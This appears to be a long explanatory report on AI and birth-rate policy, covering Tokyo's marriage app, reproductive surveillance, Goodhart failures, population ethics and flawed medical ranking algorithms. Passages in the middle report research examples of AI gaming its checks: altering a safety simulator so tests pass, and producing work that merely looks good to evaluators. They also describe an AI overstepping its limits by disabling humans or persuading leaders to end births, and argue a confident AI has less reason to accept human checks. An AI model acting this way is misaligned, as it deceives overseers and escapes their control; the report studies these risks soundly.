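Tokyo's total fertility rate stayed at 0.96, the lowest of any prefecture. Births can increase while this rate stays the same if more women reach the usual ages for having children. In Tokyo, women in their thirties have almost 70 percent of the babies. In 2025 the city had about 7,000 more women in their thirties than the year before, mostly because women already living there had turned 30.

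Based on the factsheet's figures, the change in women's ages would have raised births by about 1.4 percent, while a fall in the number of women aged 15 to 49 lowered them by 0.4 percent. Together these account for the whole 1 percent increase. Tokyo rounds its fertility rate to two decimal places, so rounding could still hide a small real improvement.

A flat fertility rate might also be a modest success, since the national rate fell from 1.15 to 1.14. Tokyo's government points out that births rose in only four of Japan's 47 prefectures in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Tokyo had 2,278 more births than a year earlier, most of the national increase of 2,788.

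But some of Tokyo's gain may be other prefectures' loss. In 2025, 78,000 more people in their twenties moved to Tokyo than left. The city replies that more people in their thirties leave than arrive, so couples are not moving there just to have a baby. But the factsheet also explains that young people come to Tokyo to study or work, then meet, marry and have children there. Some of them would presumably have had those children in their home prefectures.

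Births were also recovering elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the app. According to 子不语's *出生人口连跌10年，这个东亚国家，要触底反弹了？* (2026), births in Japan held steady at about 1.2 million a year from 1990 to 2000, and women born then are now reaching the age at which Japanese women typically have a first child. South Korea has a similarly large generation, and its births rose by 15.4 percent in the first half of 2026. More women in their thirties and more marriages had already contributed to an increase there in 2025, according to Financial News' *250,000 babies born last year, the highest in four years* (2026).

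Hoshino (2026), in *出生数はそろそろ下げ止まるのか？*, suggests that a labour shortage has also made it easier for young people in Japan to marry and have children by raising their wages faster than those of other age groups. First births fell by only 1.0 percent nationwide in 2025, compared with 4.8 percent the year before, which fits the recovery in marriages. The national government had directed its largest new benefits at families with three or more children. Births of third and later children also fell more slowly than before, but Hoshino does not think the evidence is strong enough to credit the policy.

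Tokyo introduced many other policies around the same time as the app. It made nursery care free for first children in 2025, began subsidizing pain relief in childbirth, and had already started monthly payments for every child. Comparing births before and after cannot separate the effects of these policies from each other or from those of the economy. CNA's *Japan is spending billions to encourage people to have babies* (2026) reports that experts say it is too early to credit government policies for the small rise in Japan's births.

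### How could Tokyo test the app?

Some members who married through the app would have married someone else without it, so counting these couples doesn't show how many marriages the app caused. Comparing members with non-members would not solve this problem, because people who pay a fee, gather certificates and sit through an interview are probably more determined to marry than other single people.

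A lottery would give a much better answer. Suppose 10,000 people qualified, and Tokyo admitted a random half at once and the rest two years later. If 400 of the first group and 350 of the second had married by the end of those two years, the app would have led about 50 more people to marry, even if 200 of the 400 had met their spouse through it. Marriage and birth records could then show whether the first group also had more children, though this would take several more years.

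Even a lottery could overstate the app's effect, because members might marry people who would otherwise have married someone on the waiting list. Tokyo could check for this by introducing such a service in some districts before others and comparing the total number of marriages.

Another experiment could test whether the AI adds anything. The app could suggest partners to some members using its compatibility model, and to others at random from people who met their basic requirements. The experiment would also have to separate good matching from the encouragement a high rating gives, since a compatibility score can seem accurate partly because people believe it. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid said that when it told some poorly matched users they were good matches, they were more likely to have a conversation.

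### Watching pregnancies and births

Members of Tokyo's app choose to tell the city their income and hopes for marriage. Other governments collect information about reproduction without giving people that choice, and some use it to punish them.

In Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, officials recorded birth-limit violations as grounds for detention. The Associated Press reported in 2020 on leaked records from Karakax county that listed 484 people held in camps. For 149 of them, the reason given was having too many children, the most common reason on the list. The records also described detainees' relatives, social contacts and religious habits.

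Xinjiang's police also use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, identity records, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the mobile app that officials use with the platform. Some of the rules it found were simple, such as investigating a driver who was not the car's registered owner.

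The Karakax records are strong evidence that officials detained people over the number of children they had. They do not show that an algorithm selected those people, since an official with an ordinary household register could have found them.

Xinjiang's birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2019, according to official statistics. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office found credible indications that the authorities had violated reproductive rights by enforcing birth limits coercively. Some researchers and governments allege that this enforcement is part of a genocide. China denies this and says it only began to apply the same birth limits to every ethnic group.

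Iran uses health records to try to raise births. A 2021 law restricted free contraceptives and voluntary sterilization, and told the health ministry to record pregnancies, births and abortions from public and private clinics, laboratories and imaging centres. The law also requires confidentiality. Critics allege that officials use positive pregnancy tests to identify women who might seek an abortion and pressure them. The law shows that the government wanted such a registry, but not how often officials use it to pressure women.

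A registry can also have ordinary medical uses. Since 2022, Poland has required doctors to enter pregnancies in patients' electronic records. Its government said this would help doctors treat women safely, for example by avoiding drugs that could harm a pregnancy. Opponents feared that prosecutors would use the entries to investigate abortions, which Poland had almost entirely banned.

Any of these systems can be dangerous without machine learning. An official can compare a pregnancy registry with birth records to find women whose pregnancies were not followed by a recorded birth. At least one in ten known pregnancies ends in miscarriage, so this search would wrongly put many women who had miscarried under suspicion.

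Machine learning would let a government guess things no one had recorded. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the American retailer Target used purchases of about 25 products to estimate which customers were pregnant. A state with access to shopping, location and phone data could make similar estimates about women who avoided clinics. There is no good public evidence that Xinjiang or Iran does this.

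Better data would make a policy like Decree 770 easier to enforce. Ceaușescu's government had to send doctors into factories to look for pregnancies, and women could often hide from the doctors or find someone willing to help. With a database, officials can check every woman in a country at little extra cost, though they still need people to act on the results.

### Effects nobody chose

Technology may also change birth rates without any government intending it. AFP's *Killing the mood* (2026) reports that new American studies suggest smartphones are a key cause of falling birth rates. Phones may reduce births by replacing time that young people would otherwise spend together. They also spread across most of the world within a few years, which could help explain why births have fallen in countries with very different economies and policies.

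The timing alone proves little about whether smartphones reduce births. The world's fertility rate had been falling for more than forty years before the first iPhone. In the United States, births peaked in 2007, the year the iPhone went on sale, but a severe financial crisis followed soon after. Any study that compares phone use with births over those years must separate the effect of phones from the effect of the crisis.

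Researchers can estimate a technology's effect on births by comparing places that got it at different times. The economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea did this for television in Brazil, where the network Globo expanded gradually from the 1960s. Its soap operas mostly showed small families, and most of the leading female characters had no children. Women had fewer children in areas that could receive the channel, and the difference was larger among poor women. This may partly explain why Brazil's fertility fell steeply with hardly any government family planning.

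A similar study of smartphones would compare areas that got fast mobile networks earlier with areas that got them later. Phone companies usually build first where people are richer or live closer together, and births may be falling faster in those places anyway, so researchers would need to compare birth trends from before the networks arrived. They would also need to follow women long enough to tell postponed births from births that never happen. If phones mainly help teenagers avoid unwanted pregnancies, fewer births would be good for many of the people involved.

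Internet access can raise births as well as reduce them. Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella found that the spread of broadband in Germany raised fertility among highly educated women aged 25 to 45, probably because it let them work from home. A planner who restricted internet access to raise births could therefore prevent some.

AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners, might compete with human relationships more directly. Japan's biggest dating app has launched an AI girlfriend app, according to a SoraNews24 headline. But no one knows whether companions reduce births, and they could help some shy people practise for a relationship.

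The closest evidence is about loneliness. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and to spend less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people used text or voice, but participants chose how long to use it. Heavy use may therefore have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

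## Why can raising a measure of welfare make people worse off?

Ceaușescu's decree raised births for a few years, while illegal abortions killed thousands of women. Even a planner who cared about Romanians and chose a better measure than the number of births could do harm by pushing it far enough, if it left out anything people value. And when a policy changes who will be born, philosophers disagree about how to add up welfare, even assuming perfect information about how well each person's life is going.

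### A measure that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a robot an incomplete goal. The world consists of several quantities the person values, such as health, income and free time, and an increase in any of them raises the person's welfare. Each quantity has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one quantity only by lowering another. The robot's score counts only some of these quantities. The robot keeps changing the world, in any way the limits allow, until its score is as high as possible.

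They prove that if this process settles down, every quantity the score omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted quantity were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little without losing any score and use the freed resources to raise a quantity that counts. The score would then go up, so it can't have been at its maximum.

In a simple example, a health service has 100 units of resources. It spends m units on extending lives, which it measures, and u units on relieving dying people's pain, which it does not measure. True welfare is √m + √u, so each additional unit spent on either does less good than the one before. At first, m and u are both 36, and the other 28 units are unused.

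| Step | m | u | Measured part (√m) | True welfare (√m + √u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36 | 36 | 6 | 12 |
| Idle resources go to m | 64 | 36 | 8 | 14 |
| Half of u moves to m | 82 | 18 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| The rest of u moves to m | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The measured part improves at every step, but true welfare improves only while there are idle resources to use. The best possible result, about 14.1, would need 50 units on each part. Welfare still stays above its starting level until the service has taken about 31 of the 36 units from pain relief. Until then, anyone who compared welfare with its starting point would conclude that the change had helped.

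Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that under some conditions the loss has no limit. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that something the measure leaves out can fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that these conditions exclude any welfare scale with a lowest point, though a measure can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

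Neth proposes a simpler condition. Maximizing a measure will eventually do harm if something it omits is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which that thing falls to its minimum is worse than today. The health service meets this condition because welfare without any pain relief is at most 10. But if the service had started with only 16 units on each, welfare would have been 8, and ending at 10 would have been an improvement. So a crude measure can help people who are badly off and harm people who are doing fairly well.

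These results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. They also assume the robot can shift resources freely. An AI that only ranks patients for home visits can't close a hospice to pay for more visits, but one in charge of a whole health budget could.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

A measure can go wrong in ways other than omitting something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

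Regressional failure comes from chance. If a ministry ranks clinics by how many newborns survived last year, the top clinics will be partly good and partly lucky. When luck and quality vary by the same amount, a clinic that scores 10 points above average is typically only about 5 points better than average. The ministry should still copy the top clinics rather than pick some at random, but it should expect smaller gains than the scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no imperfect measure can avoid this. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), it is also the easiest failure to correct for, because a planner who knows how noisy the scores are can adjust them.

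Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions stops holding at extreme values. People with type 2 diabetes tend to have fewer complications if their blood sugar is lower. Researchers in an American trial called ACCORD therefore gave some patients intensive treatment to bring their blood sugar close to that of healthy people. They stopped this treatment early, in 2008, because 257 of these patients had died, compared with 203 in a standard-treatment group of almost the same size.

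Causal failure happens when a planner changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. In Japan the number of marriages helps predict the number of births, partly because some couples marry to have children. If the government paid couples to marry, people with no wish for children would marry too, and marriages would rise by more than births. The diabetes trial may also be a causal failure, if the drugs did harm that was unrelated to blood sugar.

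Adversarial failure occurs when other people manipulate a measure to serve their own aims. If a government publishes surgeons' death rates, a surgeon can lower their own rate by refusing to operate on the sickest patients. Similarly, Indian officials met sterilization targets by sterilizing men too old to have more children.

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy, so it helps to know which kind is likely. A randomized trial can expose a causal mistake, but a trial of a moderate policy reveals little about an extreme one. Surgeons may also behave well during a trial and start turning patients away afterwards.

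### When is the failure mild?

Goodhart's law does not always lead to disaster. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a measure as the sum of the true goal and an error, and works out what happens to the goal among options that score higher and higher on the measure. The result depends largely on how common extreme values are. In statistical terms, adult height has a light tail because nobody is twice as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail because a few people have thousands of times the average.

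If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving as the score rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, although among the very best scores the measure no longer helps distinguish a good option from a slightly better one. The outlook is worse if the error has a heavy tail and the goal does not, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an enormous error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

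*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that the relative thickness of the two tails mainly decides which of these outcomes occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the relationship between the goal and the error also matters. In their example of the strong form, large errors tend to come with low values of the goal. With one choice of settings, each doubling of the score the planner demands eventually cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter of what it was. Making the error's tail lighter made the goal fall faster, the opposite of what one would expect from the tails alone.

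Nobody has measured the tails of the error distribution for population policies. They seem likely to be heavy, since most policies have modest side effects and a few, such as China's sparrow campaign, have enormous ones.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes an experiment in which a checker chose the best of many answers to a problem, and the researchers compared its choice with the true score. When the checker was itself a trained model, the true score peaked with about 512 answers to choose from and fell to 0.10 with 2,048, while the checker's own ratings kept rising. When the checker tested answers by running them, the true score rose steadily to 0.83. A planner has no equally reliable test for welfare. It can count deaths, but it can't run a program to check whether a policy has made people's lives better, and some effects take decades to appear.

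If a measure of welfare is never wrong by more than one point for any policy an AI could choose, the policy with the highest score is at most two points worse than the best one. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an error can be small in every tested case and much larger for the policies an optimizer finds. People may also miss the larger error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that large AI models that exploit a flawed score rarely fail in an obvious way, and instead learn to produce work that looks good to whoever evaluates it.

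In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine how bad the outcome could get. They consider an AI with a fixed goal judged only by results, such as "raise life expectancy", and enough skill to find the highest-scoring policy. They define a catastrophe as a result clearly worse than an AI acting without any knowledge would produce. In one of their examples, an electricity company tells an AI to reduce power cuts and pass regular safety simulations. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, doing more damage than a less capable AI could have done.

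Under certain conditions, a safe goal for an AI provably has to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Any one good outcome the designers describe may turn out to be impossible, so the AI also needs to know which alternatives are acceptable. If any particular outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designers need roughly a million times as much information.

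The main version of the proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, since anyone who knows that famine is bad in one province knows that it is bad in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the amount of information required could still be huge. But their argument assumes that if one outcome in a group cannot be achieved, neither can the others. A broad group such as "nobody starves" can be achieved in many ways, and for such groups the theorem would require far less information.

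### Average or total?

Suppose a planner could measure everyone's well-being without error, on a scale where 0 means a life with as much bad in it as good. It would still have to choose between the sum and the average, and a birth can raise one while lowering the other.

| Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Ten people at 8 and ten at 2 | 100 | 5 |
| The same twenty and a hundred people at 1 | 200 | 1.7 |

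Average welfare would be higher if the ten people at 2 had never been born, even though their lives are worth living. If the average counts only people who are alive now, their deaths would raise it just as much.

Life expectancy is an average. Imagine that 90 of every 100 babies can expect to live to 80, and the other 10, born in a poor region, to 50. The national figure is 77. If a planner discouraged people in the poor region from having children until no babies were born there, life expectancy would rise to 80 without anyone living longer.

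A planner who maximizes total welfare would accept the hundred people at 1 even if their arrival reduced the original twenty to 1 as well, because the total would still rise from 100 to 120.

The philosopher John Broome showed why it is hard to treat births as neutral, so that a new person makes the world neither better nor worse. Compare having no child, having a child with a lifetime welfare of 3, and having the same child with a lifetime welfare of 6. If each birth is exactly as good as no birth, the two births must be equally good. But the life at 6 is better for the child and no worse for anyone else. Counting only people who already exist has a similar problem, because it gives a planner no reason to prevent the birth of a child who would live in constant pain.

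Anyone who sets a goal that includes births takes a position in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. A government that tells an AI to raise the birth rate has assumed that a larger population is better, at least up to a point. If the government only needs workers to pay for pensions, the AI should also consider later retirement and immigration.

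The choice is not neutral just because the government makes it. Korinek and Balwit (*Aligned with Whom?*, 2022) call an AI directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it considers the welfare of everyone it affects. An AI that enforced Decree 770 exactly as Ceaușescu wished would have been directly aligned. Social alignment is hard to define for policies on births, because it is unclear whether the people affected include those whose existence depends on the policy.

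### The repugnant conclusion

The most famous objection to maximizing total welfare is the "repugnant conclusion," named by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he observed that for any large population of very happy people, some far larger population would have more total welfare and so count as better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living.

Rejecting the total view does not get rid of the problem, because a few mild assumptions lead to the same conclusion. If ten people each have a welfare of 8, adding ten people at 2, who have lives worth living and harm nobody, does not seem to make things worse. Replacing this population with twenty people at 6 then looks like an improvement, because the total rises from 100 to 120, the average rises from 5 to 6, and everyone is equal. It follows that twenty people at 6 are at least as good as ten at 8. If twenty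 people at 1 are then added, replacing all forty with people at 4 again raises both the total and the average. Enough repetitions produce an enormous population with lives barely worth living, which by this reasoning is at least as good as the original ten.

Avoiding that result means rejecting one of the steps. Someone could say that adding happy people sometimes makes the world worse, or that one population can be worse than another despite having higher total and average welfare and more equality. Someone could also accept that each population in the chain is at least as good as the one before, but still hold that the last is worse than the first. A planner would find this last view hard to act on, because it could approve each change in a series and reject their combined effect.

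Other philosophers, most notably Gustaf Arrhenius, have turned such puzzles into impossibility theorems. Arrhenius proved that no way of ranking populations can satisfy a short list of conditions that each seem very hard to deny. One condition is that creating people with bad lives is never better than creating people with good ones when nobody else is affected. The average view violates this condition. If ten people have a welfare of 8, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to about 7.2, while adding ten people at 2 lowers it to 5, so a planner who maximizes the average would add the one person with a bad life.

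More data or computing power cannot solve this, because the conditions contradict each other whatever the facts are. Some philosophers think the least bad option is to accept Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". In 2021, twenty-nine philosophers and economists published a joint statement that a theory should not be rejected merely because it implies this conclusion. One reason to doubt people's reaction to the conclusion is that they find it hard to imagine very large numbers. But a government would find it hard to defend a policy by telling its citizens that their intuitions about it were unreliable.

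### Could a rule against harm end births?

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a strong rule against causing harm could lead an AI to oppose births altogether. Most versions of deontology, the approach of following moral rules instead of maximizing a total, include such a rule, which makes the approach seem safer.

The argument starts from a common view that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. That is why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save another. Anyone who has a child creates a person who will feel both pleasure and pain. If causing pain counts as a harm and causing pleasure as a benefit, having a child is wrong unless the pleasures greatly outweigh the pains. If harms weigh ten times as much as benefits, a life with 80 units of happiness and 10 of suffering has a value of 80 −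 (10 × 10) = −20. By this argument, creating that person would be wrong even if they were very glad to be alive.

The philosopher David Benatar reached a similar conclusion by arguing that most lives are very bad. D'Alessandro's argument relies only on the weaker claim that the good in a typical life does not outweigh the bad by a large enough margin.

An AI that thought births were wrong might still do nothing to prevent them. Most deontologists hold that moral rules govern what each agent does, so a rule against harm would forbid the AI to sterilize people, even to stop them from breaking the rule by having children. D'Alessandro describes two ways the AI might prevent births anyway. If it expected humans to use it to create vast numbers of new people, perhaps by settling other planets, it might disable humans now to avoid doing greater wrong itself later. Or it might persuade people to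 stop having children, which breaks no obvious rule, and a very persuasive AI might need to convince only a few leaders.

One reply is to give harms less extra weight. If they count only twice as much as benefits, the same life scores 80 − 20 = 60, and having the child is permissible. D'Alessandro acknowledges this option but notes that the closer the two weights get, the more the rule resembles maximizing a total. Even with the weight on harms lowered from ten to two, though, the rule would still forbid killing one person to save one other.

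Another reply is that creating someone is not a harm of the relevant kind. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh holds that if an action does not increase anyone's risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. D'Alessandro accepts this as the right answer to a related argument, by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, that people should do as little as possible because almost everything they do affects who will be born. The principle might apply to births too, since someone who doesn't exist yet has no risk to increase. But something else would then have to explain why it is wrong to create a child who is certain to suffer terribly.

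D'Alessandro does not estimate how likely an AI is to reason this way. The danger is greatest with a system that follows a few principles whatever they imply. Most people who found that their rule against harm required human extinction would conclude that the rule was wrong, and D'Alessandro warns against relying on an AI to do the same.

### An AI that is unsure of its goal

If every simple goal has flaws, an AI could treat its goal as uncertain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long recommended this. In 2017, he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues showed that this uncertainty can give an AI a reason to let people switch it off.

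Suppose an AI estimates that a policy has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the AI first asks a person who always knows whether the policy is good, it goes ahead only when it should, and the average rises to 6. Asking is still better if the person is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. But if the AI is 99 percent sure that the policy is good, asking is better only if the person is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. The more confident the AI is, the less reason it has to seek this check, whether or not its confidence is justified.

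Uncertainty also helps when a measure is incomplete. Suppose the health service's AI gives a 50 percent chance that pain relief matters as much as longer lives, and an equal chance that it doesn't matter at all. The AI would do best to spend 80 units on extending lives and 20 on pain relief. True welfare would then be about 13.4, compared with 10 if it ignored pain relief. If it gave only a 10 percent chance that pain relief matters as much, it would spend about 1 unit on it, and welfare would be 10.9, still worse than at the start. Uncertainty wouldn't help an AI that had never considered pain relief.

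Making an AI uncertain about which view is right works less well for population ethics. Suppose an AI assigns a 90 percent chance to the average view and 10 percent to the total view, and must decide whether to add the hundred people with a welfare of 1. Adding them would lower the average by 3.3 and raise the total by 100. Weighted by probability, that is a loss of about 3 against a gain of 10, so the AI would add them, following the view with the lower probability. The total view dominates more as the population grows. Scaling the two measures differently would change the result, but there is no agreed way to compare a point of average welfare with a point of total welfare.

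A more cautious AI would act only where the plausible views agree. Korinek and Balwit suggest something close to this. They think a complete ranking of outcomes for society can't be achieved, and that in practice AI systems should follow a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Such an AI could still recommend treating sick children, but it would often make no recommendation about whether more children should be born. Parents would decide that, which is roughly the position the Cairo conference took in 1994.

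### Stopping short of the maximum

The health service did well until it ran out of idle resources, so another defence is to stop optimizing before the measure fails. Neth calls this "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best measure available and stopping when things start to get worse. This requires people to know whether overall welfare is rising or falling, even though they can't measure it. In Prussia's spruce forests, finding this out took about a century. Welfare may also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a drought, so people would have to work out whether the policy caused the fall.

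Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by changing the measure over time. Once the service devotes 64 units to extending lives and 36 to pain relief, an extra unit of pain relief does more good than an extra unit of life extension, so people should tell the robot to increase pain relief instead. If they keep correcting the robot, and it leaves everything else unchanged at each step, welfare reaches its maximum. Neth replies that this requires people to measure every quantity and know how much each one matters, and people who could do that would not need a proxy.

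Limiting the AI itself requires less knowledge. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law, which says that some degree of optimization, paired with some measure, is better than doing nothing, even when unlimited optimization would be catastrophic. The proof does not show how to find that degree or that measure.

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method called quantilization in 2016. If one policy in a list of 1,000 ordinary ones would be a catastrophe but gets the highest score because of an error, an AI that maximizes the score will choose it. An AI using quantilization could instead pick at random from the 100 highest-scoring policies. It would then have only a 1 percent chance of choosing the catastrophe, and would still avoid the 900 policies with lower scores. In general, picking at random from the top tenth of a list makes a disaster at most ten times as likely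 as picking at random from the whole list.

A 1 percent risk of famine is still far too high, and an AI that took that risk a hundred times would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one famine. The method also needs a list of ordinary policies that are nearly all safe, but a list from the 1970s would have included sterilization quotas.

How an AI is limited also matters. Developers often train a model to score well while penalizing it for moving too far, on average, from its earlier behaviour. If the scores have a heavy tail, the model can keep this penalty low by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely doing something that is mistakenly given an enormous score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that choosing the best of a fixed number of ordinary answers avoids the most severe form of this failure for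 a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. But the number has to be small enough, as the experiment with 2,048 answers showed.

A modest goal does not rule out harsh methods, either. A government could ask an AI to raise fertility to 2.1 children per woman and then stop, and the AI might still find that banning contraception was the quickest way to get there. Haryana's official sterilization target for 1976–77 was also modest, but the state's police still raided Uttawar.

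## Where does AI already decide who gets health care, and what has gone wrong?

Hospitals, insurers and charities already use AI to choose which patients get help from a nurse, a liver transplant or a phone call. Sometimes the software ranks patients wrongly because it measures something other than what its designers wanted. In other cases it works as intended, but the patients ranked lowest have good reason to object to the designers' goal.

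### Predicting costs instead of illness

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and a team of nurses to coordinate their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used tools.

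The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the cost of their care in the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3 percent of predicted costs for the programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling the rest of the top 45 percent.

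At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients had more trouble getting to appointments, and that discrimination and distrust also reduced the care Black patients received. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

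The researchers simulated a fairer ranking to estimate the effect on enrolment. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next patients in line from the two groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

That simulation assumes the hospital knows how ill everyone is going to be. A more realistic experiment produced a smaller change. The researchers trained new models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest, changing only what the models learned to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The highest-risk group chosen by the illness model accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs,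 compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model, so the cost model was better at finding expensive patients.

Human review corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black; the share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

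The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers to train the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent.

The hospital wanted to find people who needed care, but it used cost as a proxy for need. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this measurement error.

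Even an accurate ranking by illness may not find the people a programme can help. A well-known care-management programme in Camden, New Jersey, served patients who were frequently in hospital. The economist Amy Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to ordinary care, and reported in 2020 that about 62 percent of each group were back in hospital within six months. Hospital stays fell just as sharply in the comparison group as in the programme, probably because people tend to enter such programmes when their health is at its worst.

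### A liver score with a five-year limit

A British scheme for allocating donated livers tries to predict benefit directly. Until 2018, livers went to regional transplant centres, where doctors chose patients mainly by how ill they were. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, from NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that runs organ donation in the UK, describes the national system that replaced this. The agency expected the new system to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

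According to the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, the health service chose to give each liver to the patient whose life a transplant would extend most. It had also considered choosing the sickest patient or the one likely to live longest after a transplant.

The scheme covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half of the total. Once the most urgent cases have had a chance at a liver, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. It uses 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the patient to predict how many days the patient would live over the next five years with this liver and without any transplant. In symbols, the score is

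∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

where S₁(t) is the chance of being alive t years after a transplant and S₀(t) is the chance of being alive at that time without one. The integral adds up the difference over five years. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

The designers stopped at five years because they lacked data for longer periods. A simplified example shows why this matters to younger patients.

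| Patient's age | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Actual gain | Gain counted in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 40 | 38 | 3 |
| 65 | 0.5 | 12 | 11.5 | 4.5 |

The 30-year-old would gain more than three times as many years, but the 65-year-old would get the liver.

Researchers in Edinburgh found the same pattern when they applied the score to data from 1,808 patients ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, though the disease was about equally severe in both groups. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost identical, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, because most patients survive the full five years. But without a transplant, predicted survival was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones.

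Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score therefore mostly measures need, although it was adopted to account for benefit as well. They also report that a patient group warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In 2023, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*.

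One of them was Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, whose case the *Financial Times* reported that year. She learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal.

A doctor told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority. NHS Blood and Transplant denied a similar claim about people under 40. It told Narayanan and colleagues that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three years, and another 285 through other routes. These figures show that the score did not completely exclude young people, but not whether it gave them a fair chance.

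### Why did cancer improve a patient's predicted survival?

The score also wrongly lowered the priority of some patients with liver cancer. In its first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through it. They were 58 percent more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or become too ill. To find the cause, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, simulated patients with chronic liver disease and then added cancer without changing anything else. Adding a small tumour typically doubled a patient's predicted survival without a transplant, which lowered the score.

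The scheme used separate statistical models, based on different data, for patients with and without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. They compare this with an earlier model that predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients did fare better in the data, because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger.

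Some doctors defended the score in *The Lancet*, pointing out that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and that their cancer may return after an early transplant. This might justify giving cancer patients lower priority as a group, but it does not explain why a patient's predicted survival should improve when she develops a tumour and nothing else changes.

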